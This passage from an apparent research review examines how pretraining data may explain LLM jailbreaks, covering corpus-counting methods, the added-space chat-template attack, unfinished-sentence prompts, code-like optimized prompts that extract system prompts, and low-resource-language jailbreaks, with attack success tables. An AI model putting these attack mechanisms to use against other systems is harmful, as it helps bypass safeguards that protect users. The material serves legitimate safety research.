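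The formula also underestimates the number of hits in real text, because tokens from the same subject or kind of document occur together. Most sensible three-word phrases would easily exceed the chance estimate, so exceeding it is a very weak test. The comparison strings from failed prompts are still necessary.

### The enrichment ratio

The enrichment ratio measures how strongly a string is concentrated in one corpus slice. If the string occurs c times in a corpus of N tokens, and c_s of those occurrences are in a slice of N_s tokens, then

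enrichment ratio = (c_s / N_s) ÷ (c / N) = (c_s / c) ÷ (N_s / N)

The second form is often easier to use because it needs only the slice's share of the token's occurrences and of the corpus. If 90% of a token's occurrences are in code, and code makes up 10% of the corpus, the token's enrichment ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. A ratio of 1 would mean the token is as common in code as in the corpus as a whole. The maximum here is 10, for a token that occurs only in code.

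Comparing code with the whole corpus understates the difference, because the whole corpus includes the code. The other 10% of the token's occurrences are spread over the remaining 90% of the corpus, where its frequency is one-ninth of the average. The token is therefore 81 times as common in code as outside it.

Without a separate index for code, a researcher can estimate the ratio by checking the source of each document in a random sample of hits. In a sample of 400 hits, a share of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8.7 to 9.3 for the ratio. The result depends on how the corpus labels its documents. A programming tutorial on an ordinary website usually counts as a web page, even if most of it is code.

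Small counts can easily produce high ratios. If a string occurs only once, in code, the ratio is 10, the highest possible value. A string with no connection to code has a 10% chance of this happening with a single occurrence. Three occurrences, all in code, would be stronger evidence, because the probability falls to 0.1% if they come from unrelated documents.

Enrichment also changes how often longer strings should occur by chance. If two tokens each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and an enrichment ratio of 9 in code, each is nine times as frequent in code as in the corpus overall. The pair should then occur about 2,100 times in code, even if the tokens are independent there, whereas the simple formula gives 260 for the whole corpus. For three such tokens, the expected count rises from 0.0026 to 0.19, and the probability of at least one occurrence rises from 0.26% to 17%.

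A run of code-like tokens will therefore often appear in code, and almost never elsewhere, even if it isn't a meaningful unit. Showing that the combination itself matters requires a count within code that is higher than the estimate from token frequencies within code.

### Errors in the counts

Many tokenizers encode a word differently after a space than at the start of a line or inside a longer string, and capitalization changes the token again. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so searching for "a" counts the word "a" and not every letter "a". The usual signs of a problem are a surprisingly low count for a common word, or a count that changes greatly with an added space or capital letter.

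*Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) combined the counts for lowercase and capitalized forms of each term, with and without a leading space. The form did not matter for the medical terms it studied, but it may matter a great deal in an adversarial prompt, because the model receives different tokens when the form changes. A search should count the exact form first and the other forms separately.

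A related error occurs when the index and the model use different tokenizers. All the public infini-gram indexes except a few small samples use the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits many strings differently from the tokenizers of Pythia or Olmo 3. A fragment such as "safeguar" may have zero hits because the index stores it only as part of a longer word. Infini-gram mini, which searches characters, would find it inside every "safeguard". A large difference between the two engines' counts on the same corpus, such as the Pile, suggests a tokenizer problem.

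Character searches overcount, since a search for "kill" also counts "skill". To find out what the model received in training, a researcher has to run the matching documents through the model's own tokenizer and count again.

Duplicate pages inflate the number of hits. Liu and colleagues note that many documents in the pretraining data appear more than ten times. Duplicates are easy to recognize because the text around each hit is the same. A license notice with 40 copies gives 40 hits but only one example of how people use the string. The total is still the better measure of exposure, because the model may have trained on all 40 copies, but the number of distinct contexts is better evidence of an association.

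Searching for two strings that occur near each other can also produce errors. By default, infini-gram counts them if they are no more than 100 tokens apart, and users can raise that limit to 1,000. A wider window produces more accidental matches. If one token is expected to directly follow another 260 times by chance, it should appear somewhere in the 100 tokens after the other about 26,000 times. A count that grows in proportion to the window suggests that the tokens are unrelated.

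These searches can also miss real matches. If one of the strings has more than 50,000 hits, infini-gram examines a random subset of the documents that contain it and marks the result as approximate. According to the documentation, a simple pair such as "birds" and "oil" may return zero for this reason. The limit can be raised to as much as 500,000, and if the count then jumps, the earlier count was unreliable.

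Accurate counts can still be a poor guide to what a model does. Jia and colleagues used counts from Dolma to choose the most likely diagnosis in 719 medical exam questions with five options each. Their formula got 46.7% right, compared with 44.1% for an Ai2 model trained on Dolma. Yet both were correct on only 24.8% of the questions, not far above the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated, so the model apparently reached its answers differently from the formula. A correlation between corpus counts and attack success rates could be just as misleading.

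### Published attack strings

Researchers publish adversarial prompts in papers and code repositories, and users share them on forums. Web crawlers then collect these pages into later corpora. A search may find an attack string word for word in a document that exists only because the attack already worked. Such a match gives no information about the weakness that made the attack possible.

Test questions have spread in the same way. Xu and colleagues found up to 40% of the items they checked from SQuAD, a reading test for language models, in the corpora they searched. Liu describes one test question that reached the Pile through a paper quoting it as an example, and another that reached a 2025 web crawl through a code repository's edit history.

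The clearest sign is a match too long to be a coincidence. For 20 tokens that each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of hits in Dolma by chance is about 10⁻⁸⁸. One exact match almost certainly means that the document's text came from the prompt, or that both came from the same source. Reading the document usually shows which, since a page about jailbreaks is easy to recognize.

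Partial copies are harder to find. To detect them, Xu and colleagues cut a test item into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculate the share of pieces that occur in the corpus. They call an item "dirty" if the share is at least 80% and "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%. The same method would work for long attack prompts, but short ones would need shorter pieces, which are more likely to match unrelated text.

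Dates provide another check, because a corpus collected before a string was published cannot contain copies of that publication. For strings published in the first half of 2025, researchers can use the monthly crawls in infini-gram mini to compare counts before and after publication. A string that is absent before publication and then appears on several sites probably spread from the publication. Each crawl covers a different selection of pages, so the comparison should include ordinary phrases whose frequency is not expected to change.

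Copied attacks may still affect a model. If a page shows a prompt together with a harmful answer, a model trained on it could learn to respond in the same way. This effect of the pretraining data differs from the one under investigation, in which ordinary code or web text leaves a weakness that an attacker later discovers. Removing these pages from the counts separates the two effects. For optimized prompts, researchers can avoid the problem by running a new search against a model whose corpus is already complete.

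## Reading the contexts around a token: formatting and boilerplate

A corpus count gives a token's frequency, but a model's response also depends on what usually follows the token. Line breaks are too common for their count to be informative, but a line break after a colon often precedes a list, and one after a greeting precedes the body of a letter. If a prompt exploits an association like this, a researcher has to read the text around the token to find it.

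### Trigger words and pointwise mutual information

Researchers were explaining attacks in this way before chat assistants existed. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used a gradient-guided search to find trigger words, which push a model toward a chosen output when added to any input. Some of the target models were trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first (entailment), contradicted it, or did neither (neutral). Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%, with the model labeling nearly all of them as contradictions.

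Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had already found that the workers often used negation to produce a contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label 67% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

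PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

A PMI of zero means the token and the label are unrelated, and a positive value means the token is more common with that label than it is overall. If the label is a corpus slice, PMI is the natural logarithm of the enrichment ratio, so a token with a ratio of 9 in code has a PMI of about 2.2. The label can also be the type of the next token, in which case PMI measures context.

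Small counts inflate PMI just as they inflate enrichment ratios, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. If there are three equally common labels and a word occurs twice, both times in contradictions, its PMI with that label is 1.10 without the correction and 0.01 with it. A word that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a PMI of 1.04 after the correction.

Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI by its PMI with each label. All ten of the contradiction triggers they listed were in the top 3%, and "nobody" ranked first. Only five of the ten entailment triggers were in the top 5%, but triggers aimed at that label mostly failed anyway. PMI also predicted new triggers. When the researchers used words with a high PMI for contradiction as triggers, "no", "tv" and "naked" each cut accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

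PMI explained much less about models trained on SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. "Because" had the highest PMI with the words just before answers to "why" questions, and the search put it in a trigger, but some other trigger words never occurred near such answers. For "who" questions, the best of 20 triggers built from high-PMI words worked 25.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for inserting the wrong answer alone and 48.3% for a trigger from the search. For the other question types, triggers built from high-PMI words were at most three percentage points better than the wrong answer alone.

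These were small models, each trained for one task on a labeled dataset that anyone could inspect. Pretraining text has no labels, so applying the method to a chat assistant means choosing which feature of the context to measure.

### A single space after the chat template

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) chose to examine the type of token that comes next. Their study began when an error in another experiment added a space to the end of Vicuna 7B's chat template, just where the reply begins. The model then often answered harmful requests. They tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 harmful requests, with and without the space. An expanded version (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) added more models and more detail on how the replies began.

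To find out where lone spaces occur in ordinary text, they ran 10,000 samples from C4, a cleaned 2019 web crawl, through the models' tokenizers and recorded the tokens on either side of each lone space. For every tokenizer, numbers were the most common type of token after the space.

| Model | Non-refusal rate, normal template | Non-refusal rate, space added | Share of lone spaces in C4 followed by a number | Replies starting with a number, space added |
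|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% | 53% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% | 97% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% | 100% | 97% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% | 96% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% | 96% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

Without the added space, no model started its reply with a number. Lin and colleagues proposed that the space leads the model to produce a number, which starts a list, and that the list leads to an answer instead of a refusal. Size did not reliably protect models, since the non-refusal rate of the much larger Qwen2 72B rose from 0% to 37%. The effect depended heavily on where the space was placed. In Vicuna, a space at the start of the template, or just before or after the user's message, left the non-refusal rate at 3%.

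### Why lone spaces are unusual

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In "restart 3 servers", the space before "servers" shares a token with the word. Numbers are often an exception. The first two generations of Llama split numbers into single digits, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024). Newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). If these tokens don't include a space, the space before "3" has to be a separate token. This probably explains the pattern in C4.

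A lone space also makes some continuations unlikely. *SuperBPE* (2025) gives the example of a tokenizer with only three tokens, A, B and AB. The token B never follows the token A in training, because the tokenizer always turns that text into AB. If a prompt ends in A, the model will therefore assign B almost no probability, even if B is the obvious next letter.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in real models. Given the text "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B assigned the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002. In another test, a range of models had to repeat a sentence and were given the start of the repetition. When that start ended partway through a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better. The experiments covered Chinese, German and code but not refusals.

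The same effect could explain the single-space result without involving lists. A refusal usually starts with a word such as "I", and words rarely come right after a lone space token in training text. The added space may therefore make the first word of a refusal less likely. In either case, the effect would come from how the tokenizer splits all text, not from one slice of the corpus.

### Limits of the list explanation

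Only Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral switched to starting their responses with numbers when the space was added. ChatGLM's non-refusal rate rose from 8% to 62%, yet its responses never started with a number and started with a word 82% of the time. A large change in predictions isn't enough to prevent refusals. In MPT, the space replaced most of the likely next tokens, but the non-refusal rate rose by only six percentage points.

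An automatic search for single tokens found five other characters that raised Vicuna's non-refusal rate to between 12% and 81%. With Vicuna's tokenizer, such characters usually come before letters in C4, so a tendency to precede numbers can't explain their effect. Lin and colleagues also tested the 20 characters that occur most often inside longer tokens, on the theory that these would appear alone only in special contexts. Vicuna's non-refusal rates ranged from 17% to 100%, so this property predicts success poorly.

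The C4 measurement doesn't show that lone spaces introduce lists, because it recorded only the type of the next token. A number after a space is usually in the middle of a sentence, as in "about 400 pages", while the number that opens a list item usually comes at the start of a line. A number at the beginning of a reply may still lead to a list, because few other kinds of reply start with a number.

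There is better evidence that list openings lead to answers. Requiring replies to start with the number 1 raised the non-refusal rate from 0% to 28% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Requiring them to start with a space did not raise the rate in either model.

Lin and colleagues also searched 365,184 ChatGPT replies that users had shared online, with refusals removed, and found numbered lists in 27% of them. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on shared conversations like these, so its tendency to answer in lists may come from post-training.

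### The unaffected Llama models and the fine-tuning test

The Vicuna model in this study is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the two models share a tokenizer and pretraining. Yet the space raised Vicuna's non-refusal rate to 100% and left Llama 2's at 0%. Post-training therefore determined whether anything the models learned about lone spaces in pretraining affected refusals.

Llama 2's chat version starts every reply with a space anyway, so the added space supplies a token the model was about to produce, and the model continues with a word as usual. Lin and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 had learned this habit in fine-tuning. The original Llama also starts with a space, but it produces another one after the added space, and its non-refusal rate rose from 1% to 92%. Llama 3's resistance remains unexplained.

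To test their suspicion, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 instructions and responses. They trained one copy on the unchanged examples and the other on versions with a space in front. When they then added a space to the template, the non-refusal rate was 99% for the first copy and 23% for the second. The second copy was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks.

This shows that a little post-training can remove most of the weakness, at least for the character it covers. It doesn't show that pretraining caused the weakness, because both copies had the same pretraining. Practice at giving normal replies after a space should help whatever the cause, even if the space was only unfamiliar in that position. Showing that the pretraining contexts matter would require pretraining models on text in which lone spaces precede different things, then giving them the same post-training.

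### Problems with the refusal measure and the corpus

Lin and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This test measures non-refusal, so it also counts nonsense, harmless answers and refusals in other languages as harmful. They read 80 of the responses and found that the test had judged 74 correctly, which implies an accuracy of roughly 85% to 97%. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) also warns that keyword tests can err in both directions.

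Errors of this size could explain MPT's rise from 15% to 21%, but not Vicuna's rise from 3% to 100%. The rates for characters other than the space are less reliable, because those characters were more likely to produce gibberish. The space did not make the models generally incoherent. Mistral's score on a set of school math problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3%.

The choice of corpus is a more serious problem. The full pretraining data of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral are not public, so C4 had to stand in for them. A sample of 10,000 is large enough, but C4 is unusually tidy web text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains that C4 includes only lines that ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, and excludes every page with a curly bracket, because such pages often contained code.

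These rules remove most headings, table rows and short list items, where a lone space might well precede something other than a number. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) came with an uncleaned version of the crawl behind C4, so repeating the measurement on both versions would show how much the cleaning affects the result.

### Licenses, menus and repeated page text

Boilerplate is text that repeats across many pages, such as menus, cookie notices and license terms. It doesn't include spam that someone has inserted at a page's edges. C4's creators found that most of the text in Common Crawl was not natural language, and much of it was gibberish or boilerplate. Boilerplate could plausibly affect refusals because a license notice usually leads into the rest of a document and almost never into an assistant's refusal, and frequent repetition makes that continuation easy to predict.

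However, no published study appears to have traced an adversarial prompt to licenses, menus or other repeated page text in a pretraining corpus. Scraps of page formatting in optimized prompts are a reason to look for such a link, but they don't establish one because they could be filler. Deletion and replacement tests would have to rule that out first.

C4 would be a poor place to look for boilerplate, even though infini-gram makes it easy to search. Its creators deleted any line containing phrases such as "privacy policy" or "terms of use", and kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence span. A count of zero for a cookie notice would reflect these filters and would not be evidence of what other models trained on.

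Newer corpora differ in what they keep. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports tests of C4's filters for FineWeb, a large open web corpus. The rule about punctuation at the end of a line alone removed about 30% of all tokens, and FineWeb leaves it out but applies the others. Menu items might therefore survive in FineWeb, while policy notices would be rare in both C4 and FineWeb.

The reverse test that Wallace and colleagues ran on SNLI would suit boilerplate well. A researcher would choose lines only for what follows them in the corpus, without searching for lines that work against a model, and compare them with lines of the same length and frequency that lead into different text. If both sets changed the non-refusal rate by the same amount, the contexts would not explain the change.

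### Chat templates and unfinished sentences

Changes to the chat template can weaken refusals even without an added space. When Lin and colleagues gave each model templates designed for other models, every model except Mistral tended to refuse less. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) also reports harmful answers after changes to template text. Neither paper searched a corpus for the templates. The natural place to start is the post-training data, where a model learns its template. But some templates mark turns with ordinary words, and interviews or chat logs on the web may use the same words in a similar way.

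More recent models have a related weakness with unfinished sentences. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, rewrote 210 harmful questions to break off mid-sentence. They tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families and used another model to judge harm. Every model gave harmful responses more often to the unfinished versions. When the models refused, they usually did so after finishing the sentence.

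The effect still depended on the wording, since two of the nine kinds of unfinished sentence were safer than the complete question. Kim and colleagues also identified neurons whose activity rises at the end of a sentence. Amplifying them moderately made immediate refusals more common, which is causal evidence that sentence endings affect when a model refuses. Amplifying them further made the model produce unrelated text.

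Fine-tuning Llama to refuse mid-sentence mostly failed to carry over to new wordings, much as training Vicuna on spaces left it vulnerable to other punctuation. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognize particular phrases rather than the general pattern. The fine-tuning also helped more with complete questions than with the unfinished ones it was meant for, which they attribute to a conflict with the model's pretrained habit of continuing text coherently. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes a similar tendency to complete a harmful answer once it has begun. Both accounts fit Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives.

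Kim and colleagues did not search any training data. A search for the source of the models' tendency to finish a sentence before refusing would be unlikely to point to one part of the data, because nearly every document other than code consists of complete sentences. Counting how often refusals start mid-sentence in the post-training data would be more useful. If they almost never do, the models may have learned from those examples to refuse only after a sentence ends.

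## Testing code and other languages as sources

Code and individual languages are easier to test as sources than boilerplate because many corpora label them as separate slices that a developer can leave out. Both also appear in optimized prompts. The evidence for code comes mainly from patterns that Geiping and colleagues found in such prompts, while the evidence for languages comes from harmful requests that models refused in English but answered in Zulu or Bengali.

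### Patterns in prompts optimized against Llama 2

Geiping and colleagues mainly attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had extensive safety training and was small enough to search quickly. Most of their prompts made the model do things it normally wouldn't, such as repeat a fixed series of digits, swear at the user, state false facts, promise a refund against its instructions or end the conversation at once. Few were designed to make it answer harmful requests. One prompt raised the average response length from 128 tokens to 6,019.

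Another target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives an assistant. The model was also told never to reveal them. The researchers searched for attacks using one set of system prompts and tested them on another, so a successful attack had to work on new instructions. For each attack, they sampled 50 responses and measured how much of the target text each one contained. Their success rate is the average, so a rate of 70% could mean that every response revealed 70% of the instructions.

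They then counted the tokens in all their attacks. For the main Llama 2 model, the most frequent included brackets and other punctuation, a piece of the marker that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and the name of a website that hosts code for other web pages. The website's name tended to come at the end of a request, where it seemed to make the model more likely to comply. The list also included several under-trained tokens from repetitive web text, including the names of a Java programming framework and a library catalog.

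Geiping and colleagues attribute the effect of programming terms to a change in the rules the model follows. A model may have learned not to swear in conversation, but if a prompt looks like a command that defines some output, the model may continue as though it were running the command. They consider this the broadest mechanism in their results. Switching languages might work similarly, by moving the model into a kind of text where it follows its usual rules less reliably.

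One explanation for the unclosed brackets is that they confuse the model about who is speaking. The attack leaves a bracket or quotation mark open in the user's message. The model closes it in its response, as if it were still completing the user's text, and often returns to normal behavior afterward. In some cases the model then objected to its own words as though the user had written them. This pattern has at least two possible sources. Pretraining data contains many paired brackets in code, mathematics and formatted web text, and post-training teaches the model where one speaker's turn ends.

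Other patterns were unrelated to code. Many attacks contained plain instructions to carry out the task, and those aimed at refunds often named imaginary people, which Geiping and colleagues interpret as appeals to authority.

The token counts don't show which of these patterns mattered. A token can be frequent because the search favors it. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that punctuation and code fragments were more likely than words to be unnecessary. Their prompts had a different purpose, but some brackets here could also be unnecessary.

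### Barring code tokens from the search

Geiping and colleagues tested the importance of code by barring all brackets, dots and programming keywords from the search's vocabulary. This cut the vocabulary by 5.5%, from the usual 25,420 tokens made of basic English letters, digits and symbols to 24,021. Extracting the system prompt became harder but was still possible. Such a small cut in the number of tokens is unlikely to explain the added difficulty by itself.

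Other restrictions on the vocabulary show that no single kind of token was essential. Extraction worked slightly better with only the 1,582 tokens that contain no letters than with the usual vocabulary, so the attack did not need programming keywords. Brackets were not essential either, because an attack restricted to a set of 700 Chinese-character tokens succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 69% and 73% for two attacks that used the usual vocabulary.

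The most useful tokens also depended on the target. In the refund task, an attack made only of words succeeded 100% of the time, while one made only of symbols succeeded 9.75% of the time. These are single examples, but they reverse the pattern for system prompts, where symbols worked better than words.

Geiping and colleagues see "no evidence" that any of the mechanisms they describe are necessary. But their test concerns the tokens in the prompt, not the code in the pretraining data. In every condition, they used Llama 2, which had already learned to read code. A code-like attack could still depend on that training even if an attack written in Chinese does not. Testing this would require a model that had never learned code, and they did not train one.

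### Pretraining without the code slice

*DataDecide* (2025) describes a suite of models pretrained on different corpora, including Dolma 1.7, a version of Dolma 1.7 without code, and a version without mathematics or code. Chang and colleagues gave safety training to small models from this suite and tested the 1-billion-parameter models on 3,212 adversarial prompts. Each figure below is an average over six models, from three pretraining runs with two rounds of post-training each.

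| Pretraining data | Non-refusal rate, automatic judge | Non-refusal rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 54.5% | 28.7% |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 53.6% | 28.2% |
| Dolma 1.7 without mathematics or code | 51.9% | 27.3% |

Human readers found in an audit that the judge had missed many refusals, so the corrected rates are much lower. Each has a 95% interval about ten percentage points wide, and the three intervals overlap almost completely. The overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, because most of that width comes from uncertainty about the judge, which affects all three recipes in much the same way.

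The variation between models is a better guide. On the judge's scale, Chang and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs of the same recipe and 2.1 points between rounds of post-training. The standard error is therefore √(2.7²/3 + 2.1²/6), or about 1.8 points, for an average over six models, and about 2.5 points for the difference between two such averages. Removing code lowered the rate by only 0.9 points. The 95% interval for that change runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 4, so a large effect on the average is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

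This is still an indirect test of the code explanation. The prompts came from public jailbreak collections rather than a search over tokens. An average over all of them could hide a change in the few that resemble code. Removing the code slice doesn't remove all code, since web pages contain programming tutorials and the shared post-training data include coding tasks. Because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, the models without code also trained on more of everything else.

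A smaller change to the data can also affect refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took one partly trained model and made copies that differed only in their next 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total. The copies then received identical post-training. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the copies refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning but differently after the rest of post-training. This suggests a comparison right after fine-tuning could miss an effect of the pretraining data. The main versions of the final 1% included web text, mathematics and safety material, but not code.

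The code explanation therefore remains plausible but largely untested. A direct test would run code-like attacks on several models of each kind, with harmless code-like requests as a control.

### Weaker refusals in low-resource languages

The foreign words in Geiping and colleagues' prompts were mostly Chinese, German and Russian, which are all common on the web. The best-known language weakness instead affects low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and it can be exploited without an optimized prompt.

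Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the responses back into English and sorted them by hand. They labeled a response unclear if it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
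| Chinese | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

For 79% of the requests, at least one of the last four languages produced a harmful answer. Yong and colleagues regard this as a case of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. They acknowledge that they showed how the weakness works but could not explain why it exists, because OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

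Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, linked the weakness more directly to the amount of text. They sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, classing those above 1% as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages to create a test called MultiJail. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in the high-resource languages, 4.1% in the medium-resource ones and 10.2% in the low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, the rates were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%.

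These rates are much lower than Yong and colleagues' rates for Zulu, but the two studies used different requests and languages. They also defined "low-resource" differently. Deng and colleagues put Bengali in the lowest group because it has a small share of the web, despite having about 285 million native speakers, while Yong and colleagues put it in the middle group.

*All Languages Matter* (2023) found the same general pattern in four models, which were all less safe in every other language tested than in English. Llama 2's chat version was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in the other languages. The paper attributes its greater safety in those languages to Llama 2's better pretraining, since the Vicuna model tested was built on the original Llama. But the two models also had different post-training, which could just as well explain the result.

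### Three explanations of the language gap

A low refusal rate in a language can have at least three causes. The pretraining data may contain enough text in the language for the model to answer a request, but too little for safety training to work in that language or carry over from English. The model may handle the language well but have been trained on few refusals in it. Or it may handle the language so poorly that it neither refuses nor helps, in which case the low refusal rate overstates the danger.

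Scarce pretraining text could also cause poor comprehension, so a correlation with a language's share of the web can't distinguish between these explanations. They predict different results on other tests, which can therefore tell them apart.

| Test | Too little pretraining text | Too little safety data | Poor comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the responses that aren't refusals | Relevant and harmful | Relevant and harmful | Irrelevant or confused |
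| Add safety examples in the language | Little improvement | Most of the gap closes | Few harmful answers to prevent |
| Add pretraining text, keep the safety training the same | More refusals | Little change | More relevant answers, some of them harmful |
| Look for a signal of harm inside the model | Weak | Clear, but it doesn't lead to refusal | Weak |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. When GPT-4 didn't refuse requests in Zulu, its responses were usually harmful, which fits a shortage of either pretraining text or safety data. Its responses in Hmong and Guarani were usually unclear, which fits poor comprehension. Yong and colleagues note that GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request, and sometimes misread it, for example by taking a computer script to mean a script for a play.

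### Harmful answers and confused answers

The way a study handles confused answers can change its conclusion. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, reported two numbers for each language. The following rate is the share of responses that were relevant to the request, including refusals. The harmful rate is the share of those relevant responses that were harmful, so irrelevant responses don't count:

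harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + refused)

This formula would make Hmong the most dangerous language in Yong and colleagues' results, at 86%, even though only 29% of all the Hmong responses were harmful. The formula measures how reliably a model refuses requests it understands, so estimating how often a user would receive harmful help requires the share of all responses.

In Shen and colleagues' own test, GPT-4's harmful rate was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. Its following rate, the share of responses that were relevant to the prompt, was at least 98% in the high-resource languages and 65% to 82% in the low-resource ones. With irrelevant responses included, about 22% of all responses in the low-resource languages were harmful, which is too far above the high-resource rate for poor comprehension to explain.

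Unclear responses explain more of the results for small models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali across four models with public weights. Three of them gave mostly unclear responses in Somali, including off-topic text and text in other languages. The paper therefore describes its result as a gap in explicit refusals, not a rate of harmful help.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found a similar distinction in commercial models. They sent single requests in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The language significantly affected whether a response was harmful, harmless or unrelated (p < 0.001). When they compared harmful responses with all others, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.089). However, only 47 requests passed their translation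 quality check, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In longer conversations, Marx and Dunaiski found more harmful answers in languages with better machine translations. Native speakers who rewrote the opening message and adapted to the model's replies raised the success rate from 49% to 62% in isiZulu and from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski take this as evidence that poor translation had protected the models. But human testers also raised the rate from 73% to 88% in English, which needed no translation. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the testers' ability to adapt.

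### Safety training in the missing languages

Shen and colleagues tested the other two explanations by training their own models. They started with the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had received no safety training. They translated an English dataset of preferred and rejected responses into other languages, so that the training data covered five high-resource and five low-resource languages equally. They trained one model on the preferred responses with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score responses. They included Meta's chat version for comparison.

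| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning in ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

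Before safety training, high-resource and low-resource languages had nearly the same harmful rate. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages but only 9.8 points in the low-resource ones, even though both had the same amount of safety data. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap appears during safety training but probably originates in pretraining, which included too little text in the low-resource languages.

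The reward model's accuracy suggests a more specific reason why reinforcement learning failed. When picking the better of two responses, the model was right 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages but only 49.4% in the low-resource ones. That is about the same as guessing, so its rewards gave no useful training signal in those languages.

The conclusion is open to question because the safety data were equal in quantity but perhaps not in quality. A fairly small translation model produced all the non-English text. Bad translations into Hausa or Kamba would make the safety data less useful and could also confuse the reward model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect translation may have affected their measurements.

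The harmful rate also leaves out most low-resource responses. In Meta's chat version, only 36.8% of them were relevant. Multiplying the harmful rate by the relevance rate suggests that about 21% of all low-resource responses were harmful, compared with 32% of high-resource ones, which reverses the gap.

Shen and colleagues' most direct test of pretraining used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model, and 55.0% in the high-resource languages, compared with 57.4%. Both rates were 2.4 points lower, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. Shen and colleagues read the lower rate in low-resource languages as evidence that more text in those languages helps. The extra pretraining seems to have helped both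 groups slightly, though, and the result doesn't show a specific benefit from low-resource text.

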